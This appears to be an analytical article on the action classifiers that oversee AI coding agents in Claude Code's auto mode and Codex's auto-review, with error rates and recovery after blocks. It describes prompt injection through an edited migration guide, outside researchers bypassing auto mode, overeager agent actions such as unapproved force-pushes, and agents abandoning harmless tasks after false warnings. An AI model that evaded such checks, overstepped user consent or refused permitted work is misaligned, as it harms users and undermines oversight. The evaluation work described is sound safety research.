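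| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the fast filter's false blocks. It can release an action but never add a block, so the number of misses can only stay the same or rise. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented rate). Out of 10,000 actions, the fast filter alone would stop about 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and block about 850 harmless ones. With both stages, the system would stop about 8 dangerous actions and block about 40 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be correct.

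The 17% corresponds to 9 misses among 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% does not match any whole number of misses out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, which leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server.

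The 0.4% false-positive rate has a much narrower interval, about 0.3% to 0.5%, but it comes from one company's employees. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 tool calls include file reads and edits that skip the classifier. If they do, the rate among the actions the classifier reviews is higher.

If false blocks are independent, a 0.4% false-block rate gives a 55% chance of at least one in 200 classified actions. The fast filter alone would produce about 17 false blocks over those 200 actions. In practice, false blocks probably cluster, because a classifier that wrongly blocks an agent from using a company's internal server is likely to do so each time the agent tries.

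### After a block

When auto mode blocks an action, it returns the refusal to the agent as the result of the tool call, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. The session continues, because ending it at every false block would make auto mode useless for long jobs. According to Anthropic, a false alarm usually leads to a single retry.

A retry is more likely to succeed here than after a detector removes a page, because an agent can often replace a blocked command with a narrower one, such as deleting one named folder instead of everything that matches a pattern. Some actions have no substitute, though, and Anthropic does not report how often agents recover from false blocks.

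After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. An unattended run has nobody to ask, so in the original design it ended at the same limit. Under the current rules in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code refuses the action but lets the run continue. A few false alarms can no longer end an overnight job, but the limit also no longer stops a compromised agent that keeps trying harmful actions.

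Refusals now contain less information than the original design suggests. In most sessions, the agent receives only the name of the rule that was applied, such as "Data Exfiltration". If the classifier blocks a harmless bug report under that rule, the agent has to guess which detail triggered the block. Claude Code also refuses an action when the review fails to produce a verdict, for instance because the server timed out. Such a refusal hinders the agent as much as any other false alarm.

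Users can correct some of these mistakes by approving a blocked action from a list, or by authorising it in conversation, naming both the action and what makes it dangerous. Telling the agent that it may force-push is not enough, for example, but also naming the branch can clear the block. For recurring false alarms, Anthropic's configuration guide describes a setting where an operator can list the repositories, storage and domains the organisation trusts. This gives the classifier context that the user's messages may lack.

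OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, handles refusals similarly. It works inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts access to files and the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a mode in which a second agent reviews actions that need to go beyond those limits. After a denial, the main agent receives the reviewer's reasons and must find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or 10 within the last 50 reviews, interrupt the main agent's current turn. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks it again.

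*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its results with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. The agent found a safer path after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask after the other 3. These figures don't separate correct denials from false ones.

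The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had already approved. If the users were right, its false-positive rate was 0.9%. But most actions never reach the reviewer, so the denials are only 0.07% of all actions. Comparing either number with Anthropic's 0.4% could be misleading because the two systems send different actions for review.

Codex's reviewer also receives tool outputs, so it could compare the package name in an install command with the one in the migration guide, which Claude Code's classifier cannot do. However, an attacker who had edited the guide could put instructions in it for the reviewer as well as the agent.

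### What a false warning does to the agent

A warning lets the text through, so the agent may still follow an injection. If the attack leads to an action that needs review, the action classifier can still stop it. An injection that persuades the agent to weaken a password check in the project's own code might avoid review at first, because the agent can make that edit without approval.

Frequent false warnings might also make an agent give less weight to real ones. No published experiment seems to have measured this for a detector's warnings, but there is evidence of a similar effect in people. In a study for Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers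 were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer would.

Models can disregard warnings too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly disregarded a general warning that Fu and colleagues gave it. That warning was always present and did not point to any particular text, so a warning about specific text might work better.

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) provides more direct evidence that false warnings can make agents abandon legitimate work. Xiao planted a false "urgent compliance hold" in material that agents read during 51 harmless tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that an agent completed without the notice but failed with it.

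| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that stresses caution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |

With the cautious prompt, Gemini still completed 96% of the tasks that had no false notice. A team that tested only those tasks would have missed the problem. Each task ran once per condition, so ordinary variation probably accounts for some of the failures, especially for GPT-5.4, which also did worse on tasks with no false notice when told to be cautious.

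These percentages do not apply directly to auto mode, because Xiao's notices were part of the untrusted content and told the agent to stop. Auto mode's warning comes from the system, so the agent has more reason to believe it, but the warning directs the agent back to the user's request.

A Hacker News post titled *Regression* describes a case closer to auto mode's situation. A developer using Claude Managed Agents complains that every file the agent read came with a reminder to check for malware. The agent would conclude that a file was harmless, interpret the reminder as a ban on changing code, and quit. The reminder is separate from the probe, and one report cannot show how common the problem is. But the report suggests that an agent can misread a system's warning even after judging the text correctly.

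The wording of a warning may therefore matter as much as its accuracy. Xiao told agents to check a claimed risk against authoritative records before stopping, and labelled how far to trust each source. On the 15 document tasks that contained a false notice, Gemini's completion rate rose from 13% with the cautious prompt to 100%. DeepSeek's rose from 27% to 100%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73%. Xiao supplied correct trust labels, which a real system would have to infer. Still, telling the agent to check whether the library's maintainers published the package might do less harm than only urging caution.

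### Auto mode as the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview for Team customers. The mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. It is now the default in interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, though organisations can turn it off.

The classifier has also changed. Its default model is now Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6, it now receives the project's CLAUDE.md file, and its list of blocked actions has grown. Anthropic has not published a new false-positive rate, so the 0.4% rate describes an earlier version.

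Anthropic's August announcement focuses on dangerous actions. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands in the tester study, while the testers caught 13.6%. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. But a classifier can catch more attacks by blocking more actions, and neither result includes a count of false blocks.

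Anthropic also commissioned an evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Without auto mode's safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%, so the probe and the classifier had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against the older Opus 4.7, and attacks adapted to the newer models might have succeeded more often. The published results include no harmless tasks, so they don't measure how much the safeguards interfere with legitimate work.

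The announcement's one figure on blocks in ordinary use comes from Gusto, a software company, where about 10% of sessions included at least one denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and does not slow legitimate work, but the figure cannot establish either claim without data on which denials were correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% and about 26 classified actions per session, false alarms alone would affect 10% of sessions.

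Independent tests have found more errors. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the target, scope or risk was not. According to BestHub's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions (19.8%) and missed 81% of the dangerous ones. Many of the misses were file edits that skipped the classifier. The prompts were deliberately ambiguous, so the rates would be lower in everyday work, but vague requests such as "clean up the old branches" are not unusual. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that outside researchers have also found ways to bypass auto mode, and that in a few runs it blocked the agent's attempt to stop harmful code.

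*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on matched pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same user request and required the same command, but the command ran a project tool that was destructive in one task and harmless in the other. Auto mode blocked the necessary command at least once in 4 of the 102 harmless tasks (3.9%), and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The study used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so these figures are not auto mode's error rates with Anthropic's own models.

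They also ran 682 development tasks in which an obvious way of doing the work could cause damage. Agents in auto mode safely completed 44.0% of these. YoloFS, a system that shows the agent its file changes instead of blocking commands, completed 54.1% in the same Claude Code environment. However, more of its tasks ended in harm (21.2% against 14.8%). Blocking may explain part of the ten-point difference, though the systems also differ in other ways.

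Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox before approving it. The reviewing model receives a report of which files changed, which credentials the command read and which servers it tried to contact. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent a reason. The same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks' commands without the report and 1.0% with it. With the report, it blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks.

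For the altered migration guide, such a report could show that the attacker's package reads credentials during installation, which the command's text would not reveal. Caper cannot undo a message sent to an outside server, so the researchers disabled the network during the trial run. An installation that downloads a package would need a controlled connection, and a malicious package could run harmlessly in the sandbox and do its damage later.
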